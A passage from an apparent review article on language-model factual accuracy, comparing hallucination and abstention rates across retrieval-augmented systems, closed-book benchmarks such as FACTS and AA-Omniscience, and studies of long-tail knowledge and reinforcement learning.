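|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never gave a wrong answer when the passages were sufficient, but did so more than a third of the time when they were not. GPT-4o's error rate was nearly the same in both cases. All five models abstained on at least half of the questions with insufficient passages. But the researchers concluded from three larger tests that models tend to answer such questions wrongly more often than they abstain, especially when a question takes several steps. Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled the roughly 1,450 questions in those tests, and its labels had matched the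 human ones 93% of the time.

On the larger tests, the leading models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the passages were insufficient. Some of these questions had only two possible answers, so a guess was fairly likely to be right. In other cases, the model could answer from memory, either alone or combined with a partial passage. In the smaller, human-labelled set, models got only 8% to 23% of such questions right. The last term of the formula therefore depends heavily on the questions, and a system that always abstained when its passages were insufficient would sometimes lose many right answers.

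Joren and colleagues also report that retrieval makes models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% to 52% when it received passages. Part of that fall is desirable, since a model should stop abstaining when it has just read the answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a summary of the work, gives a more worrying example. Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without passages and 66.1% wrongly when the passages lacked the information needed to answer. This comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because the first figure covers all the questions and the second covers only those with insufficient passages, which may have been harder.

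The researchers tried two remedies. The first was a small statistical model that decided whether to show an answer, based on the language model's stated confidence and a label for whether the passages were enough to answer the question. With the same share of questions left unanswered, this raised accuracy on the rest by as much as 10% compared with using confidence alone. It did not help Gemma on MuSiQue, one of the multi-step tests, where Gemma did badly overall.

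Joren and colleagues' second remedy was to fine-tune a small Mistral model on 2,000 examples, with 400 of the answers replaced by "I don't know". This backfired on MuSiQue. With retrieval, the model abstained on 11.8% of questions and answered 59.4% wrongly before fine-tuning, but abstained on about 2% and answered about 75% wrongly afterwards. Shi and colleagues had much more success by rewarding models for abstaining. Joren and colleagues only trained theirs to copy example answers, and found the results unstable from one stage of training to the next.

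### Searching more than once

The systems described so far search once and then answer, so they are poorly suited to questions whose second search depends on the result of the first. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of newer systems, lists three weaknesses of the older design: irrelevant passages can distract the model, the system cannot correct a bad search, and the model cannot stop to request missing information.

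In the newer design, usually called agentic retrieval, the model controls the search. At each step it chooses whether to search, reason, use another tool or stop, and the result goes into a working memory that it uses to choose the next step. For example, to find the technical details of a server used in a project, it can look up the project, find the server's identification number and then search for that number in another database.

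Repeated searching can raise s considerably. If one search has a 70% chance of finding the needed passage and the attempts are independent, three searches have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³). But the attempts are not independent if the search system returns passages about John X instead of John XIX every time, and repeated searching cannot find a fact that is not in the collection. The model must also detect that information is still missing, or it will stop searching too soon.

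Google built that last check into a commercial product. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a component that compares the question with the retrieved passages and a draft answer. If something is missing, it identifies the gap and triggers another search. One test question asks which of the two most-watched television finales ran longer, and by how much. A simpler system might find the audience figures for *M\*A\*S\*H* and *Cheers* but not the running times, and stop there. Google's system searches again for the times and answers that *M\*A\*S\*H* ran 52 minutes longer.

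The system answered 90.1% of 824 questions of this kind correctly, even though it first had to choose which of four document collections to search. Missed documents, insufficient passages and misreading together therefore caused errors on fewer than one question in ten. The system was up to 34% more accurate than Google's standard retrieval. However, the company tested its own product, used a model as the grader, and knew that the answers were in one of the collections. When a user asks about an obscure person, the answer may not be in any document the system can search.

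### The FACTS tests

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models with and without access to documents. The closed-book test has 2,104 questions, such as who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The search test has 1,884 questions, and every model uses the same web search tool. A third test supplies a document and requires a long answer based only on it. The table shows accuracy in per cent for six of the models.

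| Model | Closed-book | Search | Supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 |
| Grok 4 | 58.6 | 75.3 | 54.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 | 58.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 |

GPT-5 mini scored 52 points higher on the search test than on the closed-book test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored less than one point higher. These differences don't measure how much search helped, because each test uses a different set of questions, which the researchers made difficult in different ways. For the closed-book test, they kept only questions that five open models had all failed without search. They chose some of the search questions because an earlier Gemini model had failed them even with search. Many of the search questions also require several steps, such as adding up the birth years of three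 Olympic boxers. On the third test, an answer fails if it contains a single unsupported claim.

The two models differed in how they failed on the search questions. Gemini 3 Pro answered about 12% wrongly and abstained on 4%, while Claude Opus 4.5 answered about 10% wrongly and abstained on 17%. By Jackson and colleagues' definition, their hallucination rates were about 73% and 37%. Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate overall but much less likely to abstain when it did not find the right answer.

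Scores have since risen a little. According to The Aggregate Digest's newsletter, *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the search test (85.6%) and the closed-book test (78.9%) in March 2026. GPT-5.2 led the test with supplied documents (76.2%).

### Claims the document does not support

The supplied-document test comes closest to isolating the fourth kind of failure, in which the model adds claims of its own. The model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens, so it doesn't have to search for information. Two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge whether the document supports every claim in the answer. They also reject answers too vague to be useful. The score is the average of their results.

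Errors compound here as in LeCun's formula. If each of ten claims has an independent 97% chance of being supported, all ten are supported only 74% of the time.

The judges make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 answers. The published rates imply that people accepted 252 answers and rejected 68. GPT-5 wrongly rejected 69 of the 252 good answers and wrongly accepted 22 of the 68 bad ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected 42 and wrongly accepted 35. GPT-5 agreed with the human ratings 72% of the time, and Gemini 76%. A judge that accepted every answer would have agreed 79% of the time but found no errors.

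If the judges wrongly rejected good answers at the same rate in the main test, a model that never added an unsupported claim would score only about 78%, close to GPT-5.2's 76%. This estimate is rough, because the judges' error rates probably vary with the model they assess. Still, it means that a score of 70% or 76% is not good evidence that a leading model adds unsupported claims to a quarter or more of its answers.

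It also supports Marcus's 2024 doubt that a dependable tool existed for checking a model's output against its source. These two judges, released in 2025, were not accurate enough to do this dependably.

### The same model with and without search

The cleanest way to test retrieval is to ask one model the same questions with and without search. The table lists these paired results. For GPT-3.5, the search system is RPDR.

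| Model | Questions | Right without | Right with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | PopQA, rarest subjects | 22.7% | 41.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | PopQA, most common | 50.3% | 52.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | EntityQuestions, rarest | 20.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | EntityQuestions, most common | 36.8% | 38.7% |
| Mistral 7B | MuSiQue (several steps) | 6.6% | 28.8% |
| Mistral 7B | HotpotQA (one or more steps) | 32.0% | 46.6% |
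| Gemini, an earlier version | FACTS two-step questions, before final filtering | 30% | 38% |

The GPT-3.5 results test the second part of the ceiling claim, that corrective layers do not remove the gap between rare and common subjects. Using retrieval, Zhang and colleagues reduced that gap from 28 points to 11 on PopQA and from 16 points to 2 on EntityQuestions. Retrieval helped most on the subjects the model handled worst without it. One would expect the opposite if retrieval only brought the model closer to its training data.

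GPT-3.5 still answered only 41.4% of the rare questions in PopQA correctly, although the top ten retrieved passages contained the answer to 74.5% of them. Some of that gap may be due to strict grading, which accepts only an exact match with the expected wording, and some is probably due to the model misreading the passages.

Retrieval also improves accuracy more than caution. Joren and colleagues found that, on MuSiQue, it made Mistral right more often and reduced its wrong answers from 63.6% of questions to 59.4%. But the model abstained much less, so its hallucination rate, the share of the questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining, rose from 68% to 83%.

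The models in these pairs are old, and the FACTS search test offers only an indirect comparison for a newer one. Cheng and colleagues removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly without search, so its closed-book score on the remaining questions was zero, at least on that attempt. With search, it answered 60% of them correctly. That figure overstates the average benefit of search, because the filter removed the questions the model could answer without it. But the result leaves little doubt that search can supply answers the model could not produce on its own.

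How many of those answers a user receives depends on the model. In Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro answered the same questions with the same search tool. The newer model got 83.8% right, up from 63.9%, which is a 55% reduction in errors, and it made slightly fewer searches per question. Some of the improvement may come from better recall, since the newer model also did better without search. The rest must come from choosing better searches and from reading and judging the results more accurately.

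## Tests of rare facts without retrieval

Closed-book tests measure how many rare facts a model recalls and how often it guesses when it does not know.

### Counting the documents behind each fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents related to each question in two large sets of factual questions. They worked mainly with models whose training data were public. Because a fact can be worded in many ways, they treated a document as related if it mentioned both the question's subject and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a document counts if it mentions both Dante and Florence. They used software to find the names in 2.1 terabytes of text.

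The count is rough. The researchers read one of the counted documents for each of 300 questions. Of these documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something useful, and 40% did not help.

Accuracy still rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

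Questions about rare facts might be harder, so the researchers made two checks. In the first, they looked at human annotators who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. The annotators were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents, perhaps because obscure subjects have shorter articles. This was a reading test, so it doesn't show what people know from memory.

In the second check, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, once on a full corpus and once without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had many relevant documents in the full corpus. On questions that had few, both models did badly, so removing the documents made little difference. This is good evidence that the model learns the answers from the relevant documents, although most of the evidence comes from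 well-documented facts.

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to match human accuracy on rare facts. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose by about the same number of points with each tenfold increase in size. Extending that trend to human accuracy gave more than 10¹⁸ parameters, about six million times the size of BLOOM-176B. The paper's introduction instead gives 10¹⁵, which is still far beyond any model of the time. The researchers did not expect more text to help much either, because the same facts were rare in all five corpora they compared.

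*Head-to-Tail* (2023) found a similar pattern in GPT-4 and Llama 2-70B, which were less accurate on less popular subjects and least accurate on obscure ones. Even for the most popular academic subjects, GPT-4 answered only 16% of questions correctly.

The size estimate assumes that larger models would resemble BLOOM in everything but size. The models in the study answered without reasoning first, and their developers had trained them for only a few passes over the data. Kandpal and colleagues suggested that more passes might help models memorise more.

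### A test of specialist facts

Developers of leading models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't count the training documents that mention each fact. The best substitute is to test facts that few people know. AA-Omniscience, the closed-book test by Jackson and colleagues, covers 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. These fields account for 44% of US wages.

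A program based on a language model wrote the questions from authoritative publications, such as official software documentation. Each question has one short, exact answer. For example, one asks which 2020 Privy Council case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. The program added the year to its first draft because several cases would have fitted without it.

Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer. They tried the questions on models from many companies and used the results to keep the test difficult, so early scores were low partly because of how they chose the questions. A model may fail a question because few documents mention the fact or because it confuses the fact with a similar one, so a difficult question isn't necessarily about a rare fact. The test therefore measures specialist knowledge, and can't show how accuracy changes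 with the number of documents that mention a fact.

In November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero, so the other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best net score, at 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook it with a net score of 13 and an accuracy 14 percentage points above Grok 4's, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

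Scores rose so much over the next year that Artificial Analysis revised the test. The new edition, v1.1, has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company dropped questions that had become too easy, as well as 600 that it had published, which developers could have used in training. It also added new questions and corrected ambiguous ones. Scores on the two editions are not directly comparable, but the new edition does not seem easier. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced it in October, models scored on average two points lower than on the old one.

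The best net score at that time was 48, by Claude Opus 5.5. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 in first place with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The other figures follow from these two:

- The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, so about 79 − 67 = 12% of its answers were wrong.
- The remaining 9% were abstentions or partial answers.
- The hallucination rate is 12 / (12 + 9), or about 57%.

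Because the published figures are rounded, the true hallucination rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

The table compares Fable 5.2 with earlier models, including two from September 2026 that appear in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). All figures except the net score are percentages. The shares of wrong and other answers, the hallucination rates of Gemini 3 Pro and Fable 5.2, and the net score of GPT-5 are calculated from the published figures.

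| Model | Edition | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | v1 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81 | −10 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | v1 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | v1 | 53 | 40 | 7 | 85 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | v1 | 63 | 19 | 18 | 51 | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | v1 | 50 | 8 | 42 | 15 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57 | 67 |

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon have almost the same net score, but Astra gave 13 more right answers and 11 more wrong ones per hundred questions.

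### Knowing more and guessing less

The share of questions that a model answers wrongly depends on how much it knows and on what it does when it doesn't know:

wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.

To separate the two factors, the next table shows how many wrong answers an earlier model from each of three companies would have given if its accuracy had been the later model's but its hallucination rate had stayed the same. The figures are percentages of all questions.

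| Company | Models compared | Wrong before | Wrong if only accuracy had changed | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 and Fable 5.2 | 31 | 10 | 12 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 30 | 19 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon | 40 | 43 | 8 |

Anthropic's improvement came entirely from more correct answers. When Fable 5.2 cannot answer a question correctly, it is no more likely than Opus 4.1 to decline, and may be slightly less likely. This comparison is the least exact of the three because it spans two editions of the test. The questions Fable 5.2 still fails are also probably the hardest, and it may be harder for the model to recognize whether it can answer those. Google's improvement came entirely from guessing far less, since Argon answered slightly fewer questions correctly than Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI improved in both respects.

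Google's previous upgrade, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, had the opposite pattern. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the newer model made 35% fewer errors on the closed-book FACTS test, which counts every question the model doesn't answer correctly as an error. But on AA-Omniscience, Gemini 3 Pro still gave a wrong answer to about 85% of the questions it did not get right.

These are separate achievements because learning a fact improves a model's answer to one question, or a few related ones, but doesn't help it identify other facts it lacks. Training can also make a model more cautious without adding facts, as Chen and colleagues did by rewarding it for avoiding false statements, although Google may have used a different method.

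Argon's hallucination rate on the new edition of AA-Omniscience is only 4%, but its accuracy was probably no higher than about 50%. The best net score among the models tested when the edition came out, which included Argon, was 48. A model with a 4% hallucination rate that gets c% of questions right has a net score of c − 0.04 × (100 − c), which exceeds 48 when c is above 50.

At that upper limit, Argon would have given 50% right answers and 2% wrong ones, compared with 79% and 12% for Fable 5.2. These figures nearly match those of the invented Models A and B, so here too Fable would score higher until the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about three times the credit for a right one. If Argon's accuracy is below 50%, Fable would stay ahead at even higher penalties.

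Someone who can check the answers would therefore do better with Fable, which finds the right one much more often, but Argon's answers are more reliable for someone who cannot.

### Size, training and time to think

Since AA-Omniscience is closed-book, these gains must come from pretraining, from feedback fine-tuning or from more reasoning before the answer.

Comparisons between models suggest that knowledge comes mostly from pretraining. Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with downloadable weights, whose sizes are public, larger ones tended to have higher accuracy. Grok 4, which shared first place for accuracy in 2025, has three trillion parameters, according to Elon Musk. That is about 17 times as many as BLOOM-176B, but only 0.3% of the lower of the two estimates by Kandpal and colleagues. The two studies used different questions, so this does not disprove the trend Kandpal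 and colleagues found for BLOOM, but it suggests that models can learn many specialist facts at a far smaller size than that trend predicted.

The hallucination rate does not follow model size in the same way. Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than the larger Kimi K2 models in 2025 because it guessed less. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the new edition, at 8%. A model that small can hold relatively few facts, but it can still abstain when it lacks one. This fits the idea that models learn to abstain in training after pretraining.

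Neither pattern shows what caused it. Larger models are often newer and may also have had more or better training data. To separate the causes, a developer would have to test a base model before and after each stage of training, but the leaderboard contains only finished products.

Comparing one model's results at different settings isolates the effect of reasoning time. Fable 5.2 had an accuracy of 77% at its "high" setting, 78% at "xhigh" and 79% at "max", with net scores of 64, 65 and 67. Extra reasoning helped a little, but even the "high" setting allows a lot of it.

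Models that do equally well on reasoning questions can differ in how much they know. Another test, HLE-Diamond, has 500 questions that mainly require reasoning and 500 that mainly require knowledge, and models answer them without tools. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both got 78% of the reasoning questions right. Both did much worse on the knowledge questions, with Opus getting 58% right and Astra 50%.

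### Facts that a model has stored but does not recall

A model may fail to produce a fact it has stored. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, compared eight pairs of models, each with an ordinary chat model and a related model trained to reason before answering. The reasoning models were usually better at recalling facts. The researchers then told both kinds to go through related facts before answering, a method they call structured prompting. The table shows percentage accuracy on PopQA for four of the pairs.

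| Pair | Chat model, direct | Reasoning model, direct | Chat model, structured | Reasoning model, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.2 | 38.6 | 31.0 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.5 | 23.7 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 42.9 | 49.4 | 54.1 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 43.0 | 51.3 | 56.9 | 56.9 |

Changing only the instruction raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by 14 points, to the level of its reasoning counterpart. Its weights had not changed, so it must already have held the information behind the extra correct answers. It may have inferred some of those answers rather than recalled them. For example, a model that recalls where a politician held office can make a fair guess at the politician's country of birth.

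The researchers found larger differences on medical codes. Code 57.95, for example, means "replacement of indwelling urinary catheter". A chat model that tried to recall it directly got it wrong, but a reasoning model first recalled the chapter, then the range of codes, then the procedure. Structured prompting reduced DeepSeek-V3's disadvantage on such questions from 24 points to 7.5. But this test is multiple-choice, so a model that recalls only the chapter can often rule out some options.

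The developers trained these chat and reasoning models in several different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment on two Qwen3 chat models:

1. They used a search tool over large public text collections to count how often the subject and answer of each PopQA question appeared together.
2. They trained each model on questions whose subject and answer never appeared together and which it had failed in three attempts.
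3. They tested it on questions whose subject and answer appeared together often, but which it had also failed in three attempts. These covered different kinds of facts from the training questions.

Accuracy on the test questions started at 0% because the researchers had picked questions that the models failed. Reinforcement learning raised it to 10.1% for the smaller model and 7.05% for the larger one. Supervised fine-tuning on the same training questions raised it only to 0.96% and 0.64%. The models may have gotten a few questions right by chance on another attempt, but that would have raised the scores for both methods.

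The researchers also varied how they trained the smaller model. Accuracy reached 2.4% when they trained it on a fixed set of its own correct answers, and 9.6% when it generated new answers throughout training and learned from the correct ones. The second result was almost as high as with the full method. The training questions did not contain the facts in the test, so the benefit came mainly from repeated practice at recalling facts the model had already stored.

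In this experiment, feedback from an answer key worked much as the ceiling claim describes, by bringing out knowledge that was probably already in the training data. That can still reduce error, and it means a model may have stored more than its first answers show. But even after training, the models failed about nine in ten of the test questions. Those questions were also about facts that were common in text, so the experiment does not show that models have stored many rare facts they cannot recall.

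### Rare answers further down the list

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, looked for rare facts among a model's less likely answers. They used beam search, which follows many of the most probable continuations at once, to collect 50 candidate answers to each PopQA question. The table shows where the right answer was, as a percentage of questions.

| Base model | First answer | Elsewhere in the 50 | Not in the 50 |
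|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13 | 19 | 68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 21 | 63 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 22 | 58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24 | 25 | 51 |

Each model's list contained the right answer about twice as often as its first answer was right. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of hidden knowledge and think popular answers crowd out the right ones. In their example, a corpus contains "Brand A shoes are red" a thousand times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue", and the model learns to associate all shoes with red.

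The figures probably overstate how much the models had stored. If a question asks for a country, 50 guesses cover many of the plausible answers. The researchers' example asks what Yungay is the capital of. The right answer, "Yungay Province", ranked 29th with a probability of about 6 in 10³³, and a model could produce it by adding a word to the name in the question. For most questions about these mostly obscure subjects, the right answer was not on the list.

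To correct the ranking, Liu and colleagues used direct preference optimisation on pairs containing the right answer and a popular wrong one, along with ordinary next-token training on the right answers. Accuracy on PopQA rose from 16% to 49% for Qwen3-8B and from 19% to 63% for Qwen3-14B.

Most of this gain was new learning. The researchers trained the models on PopQA's own facts, about 13,000 of them, in three passes, and then tested the models on PopQA. Ordinary training on the same facts, without the wrong answers, took Qwen3-8B to 39%. About two-thirds of its gain therefore came from further exposure to the facts, and the rest from training to reject popular wrong answers. Some other abilities got worse. Qwen3-4B's score on difficult reasoning tasks fell from 72% to 66%, although its score on a broad test of knowledge barely changed.

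The results show that even a small model can learn thousands of rare facts if a developer trains it on them repeatedly. Larger models gained more from the same training, with accuracy rising by 25 points for the four-billion-parameter model, 32 points for the eight-billion model and 44 points for the 14-billion model. But the developer has to know in advance which facts users will ask about and have the right answers to train on. For facts missing from the corpus, the once-seen bound still applies.

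## Tests on problems unlike the training data

Marcus's central objection to language models concerns situations that nobody thought to include in the training data.

### The outlier argument

Marcus bases the argument on experiments he ran in the 1990s with small neural networks. The networks handled new cases that resembled their training examples, but made absurd mistakes on very simple problems that differed enough from those examples. He attributes this to "localism" in how networks learn, meaning roughly that each training example mainly changes what the network does in similar cases.

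A general rule also works on cases unlike any seen before. A calculator can multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before. English speakers add "-ed" to verbs they have just heard for the first time, as in the psychologist Steven Pinker's example, "Yeltsin outgorbacheved Gorbachev". Marcus thinks neural networks have no good way to learn rules this general. He cites a crash involving an automated car and an overturned double trailer. The computer scientist Phil Koopman explains that an automated driving system may not recognise an overturned trailer if its training pictures didn't include one, while a person would see that something big was in the way.

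If Marcus is right, patching individual failures cannot solve the problem. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual event, and each happens on one car trip in a million. Together they affect about 1% of trips. A developer who adds training examples for the 100 kinds reported so far would only reduce that share to 0.99%.

A single patch can fix many errors if it teaches the model a general rule. A self-driving car that learns not to drive into large objects, for example, can handle thousands of kinds of obstacle. The dispute is therefore about how far a model's learning extends beyond its training examples, which experiments can measure.

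### When the familiar answer is wrong

*Reasoning or Reciting?*, a 2023 study by Wu and colleagues, tested language models on 11 familiar tasks with one assumption changed in each. For example, models had to add numbers in base 9 instead of base 10, or play chess with the knights and bishops swapped. They could often do the altered tasks to some extent, but did consistently worse than on the originals.

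In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 decode messages written in a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. The rule is the same in both cases, so a program that applied it would do equally well.

Those models are long out of date. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on newer ones, using 500 everyday two-option questions in which a familiar association points to the wrong answer. In one question, a user is documenting a toll error. Payroll scans receipts, but the toll agency requires the original for a refund, so the user should give payroll a copy. One of the models chose the original.

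DeepSeek V3.2 got 36.4% of these questions wrong, compared with 16.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 8.8% for GPT-5.2 and 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 211 of the 500 questions, at least one of the four models was wrong.

The other part of the test has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. The models answered each question twice, once with only the two names and once with a profile of each scientist in the prompt. The researchers also asked separately about the deciding fact for each person, to check whether the model knew it. The last column of the table is calculated from their published rates. All figures are percentages of the 2,925 questions.

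| Model | Thinking | Wrong, names only | Wrong, with profiles | Wrong with names only, though it knew both facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.9 | 0.2 | 14.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 6.2 | 0 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | none | 37.2 | 3.4 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | reasoning | 10.6 | 0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.8 | 0 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 10.3 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 2.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
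| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 3.2 | 0 | 2.5 |

Many of these errors were not due to missing knowledge. GPT-5.2 with high thinking had both facts stored in about half of the cases it got wrong. Giving the models the profiles eliminated nearly all the errors, which suggests that retrieval can help even when a model already has the facts. More thinking helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, GPT-5.2 only a little and Gemini not at all.

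Hu and colleagues think that associations common in the training data override the conditions in the prompt. Their evidence for this cause is weaker than their evidence that the errors happen. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what would happen if models simply chose the names they had seen more often. GPT-5.2 with high thinking was wrong on 8.2% of those questions and 13.5% of the others. The researchers conclude that the association causing the errors must be more specific, such as one between a person and an award, but they could not measure how often it occurs in the training data of these commercial models. Their mathematical argument also assumes much of what they set out to explain, namely that the rest of the prompt does not change which of the two candidates the model favours.

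The questions were designed to mislead, so the error rates are probably higher than on ordinary questions. Hu and colleagues also used models to write the questions, and Gemini, which did best, helped write the ones about scientists. Their results support a moderate version of the outlier argument. Models from early 2026 sometimes followed a familiar pattern even when the question stated a condition that ruled it out, but the best models did so on only a few per cent of the questions designed to provoke this error.

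### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Developers now train models heavily on problems whose answers a program can check. If the ceiling claim is right about feedback, this training should make a model more consistent at what it can already do, without enabling it to solve anything new.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

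pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Allowing 256 attempts therefore comes closer to testing whether the model can reach the answer at all, rather than how reliably it does so in one attempt.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 821 competition problems that were not in its reinforcement-learning set.

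| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning nearly tripled the share of problems a model solved in one attempt, but slightly reduced the share it solved within 256 attempts. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, an American math competition, at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. They found similar patterns in programming and in problems with images. A model trained on a stronger model's solutions did better than its base model at every number of attempts, so not all further training reduces the share of problems a model can solve in many attempts.

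The training method explains much of this. In the common version, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training rewards those that score above the group's average. If every answer fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the problem. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and writes 16 answers per group, only about one group in 600 contains a correct answer.

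The 256-attempt figures may overstate the base model's ability, because faulty reasoning can still produce the right answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. They could judge six of these problems and found at least one sound solution for five. But one solution they print as correct, to a problem about the residents of "Aimeville", contains two arithmetic errors that cancel out. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The difference between the two sums is still 1,119, so the final answer is right. Such false positives are less likely in the programming results, since a wrong program rarely passes every test.

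Several groups have since looked for problems that a base model cannot solve even in many attempts, and tried to train the model to solve them by reinforcement learning. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) based puzzles on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game about factories that sort robots. They invented a programming language for the solutions, so no training corpus could have contained any. Qwen3-4B failed every puzzle in one family in 128 attempts, and ordinary pass-or-fail training did not help.

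The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, before switching back to pass or fail. For about 450 more training steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose abruptly, and it eventually solved all the test puzzles in that family. On separate tasks about bouncing balls, trained models could handle harder versions and new combinations of what they had practised, but they mostly failed when a task needed a different kind of solution.

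Longer training may also help. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that about 16,000 GPU-hours of training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's single-attempt scores by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles. These results do not settle the dispute, however, because Yue and colleagues also found single-attempt gains.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language, so they could check exactly what was new. The language's rules replace short strings with single letters, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The model had to reduce a long string to one letter, and on the hardest problems it would run out of space if it applied one rule at a time. The base model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts.

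After reinforcement learning, the model could usually solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts not in its original training, such as replacing "bae" with "a" in one step. Each valid shortcut combines rules the model had already learned. Qwen3-4B showed the same effect on a task about simplifying logic circuits.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) supports parts of both positions. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved in 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 points. Showing each model about 20 worked solutions to problems at the edge of its ability before reinforcement learning, and repeating this cycle three times, raised the share to 9.8 points above that of the base models. The solutions came from a teacher, so the extra ability did not come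 from reinforcement learning alone.

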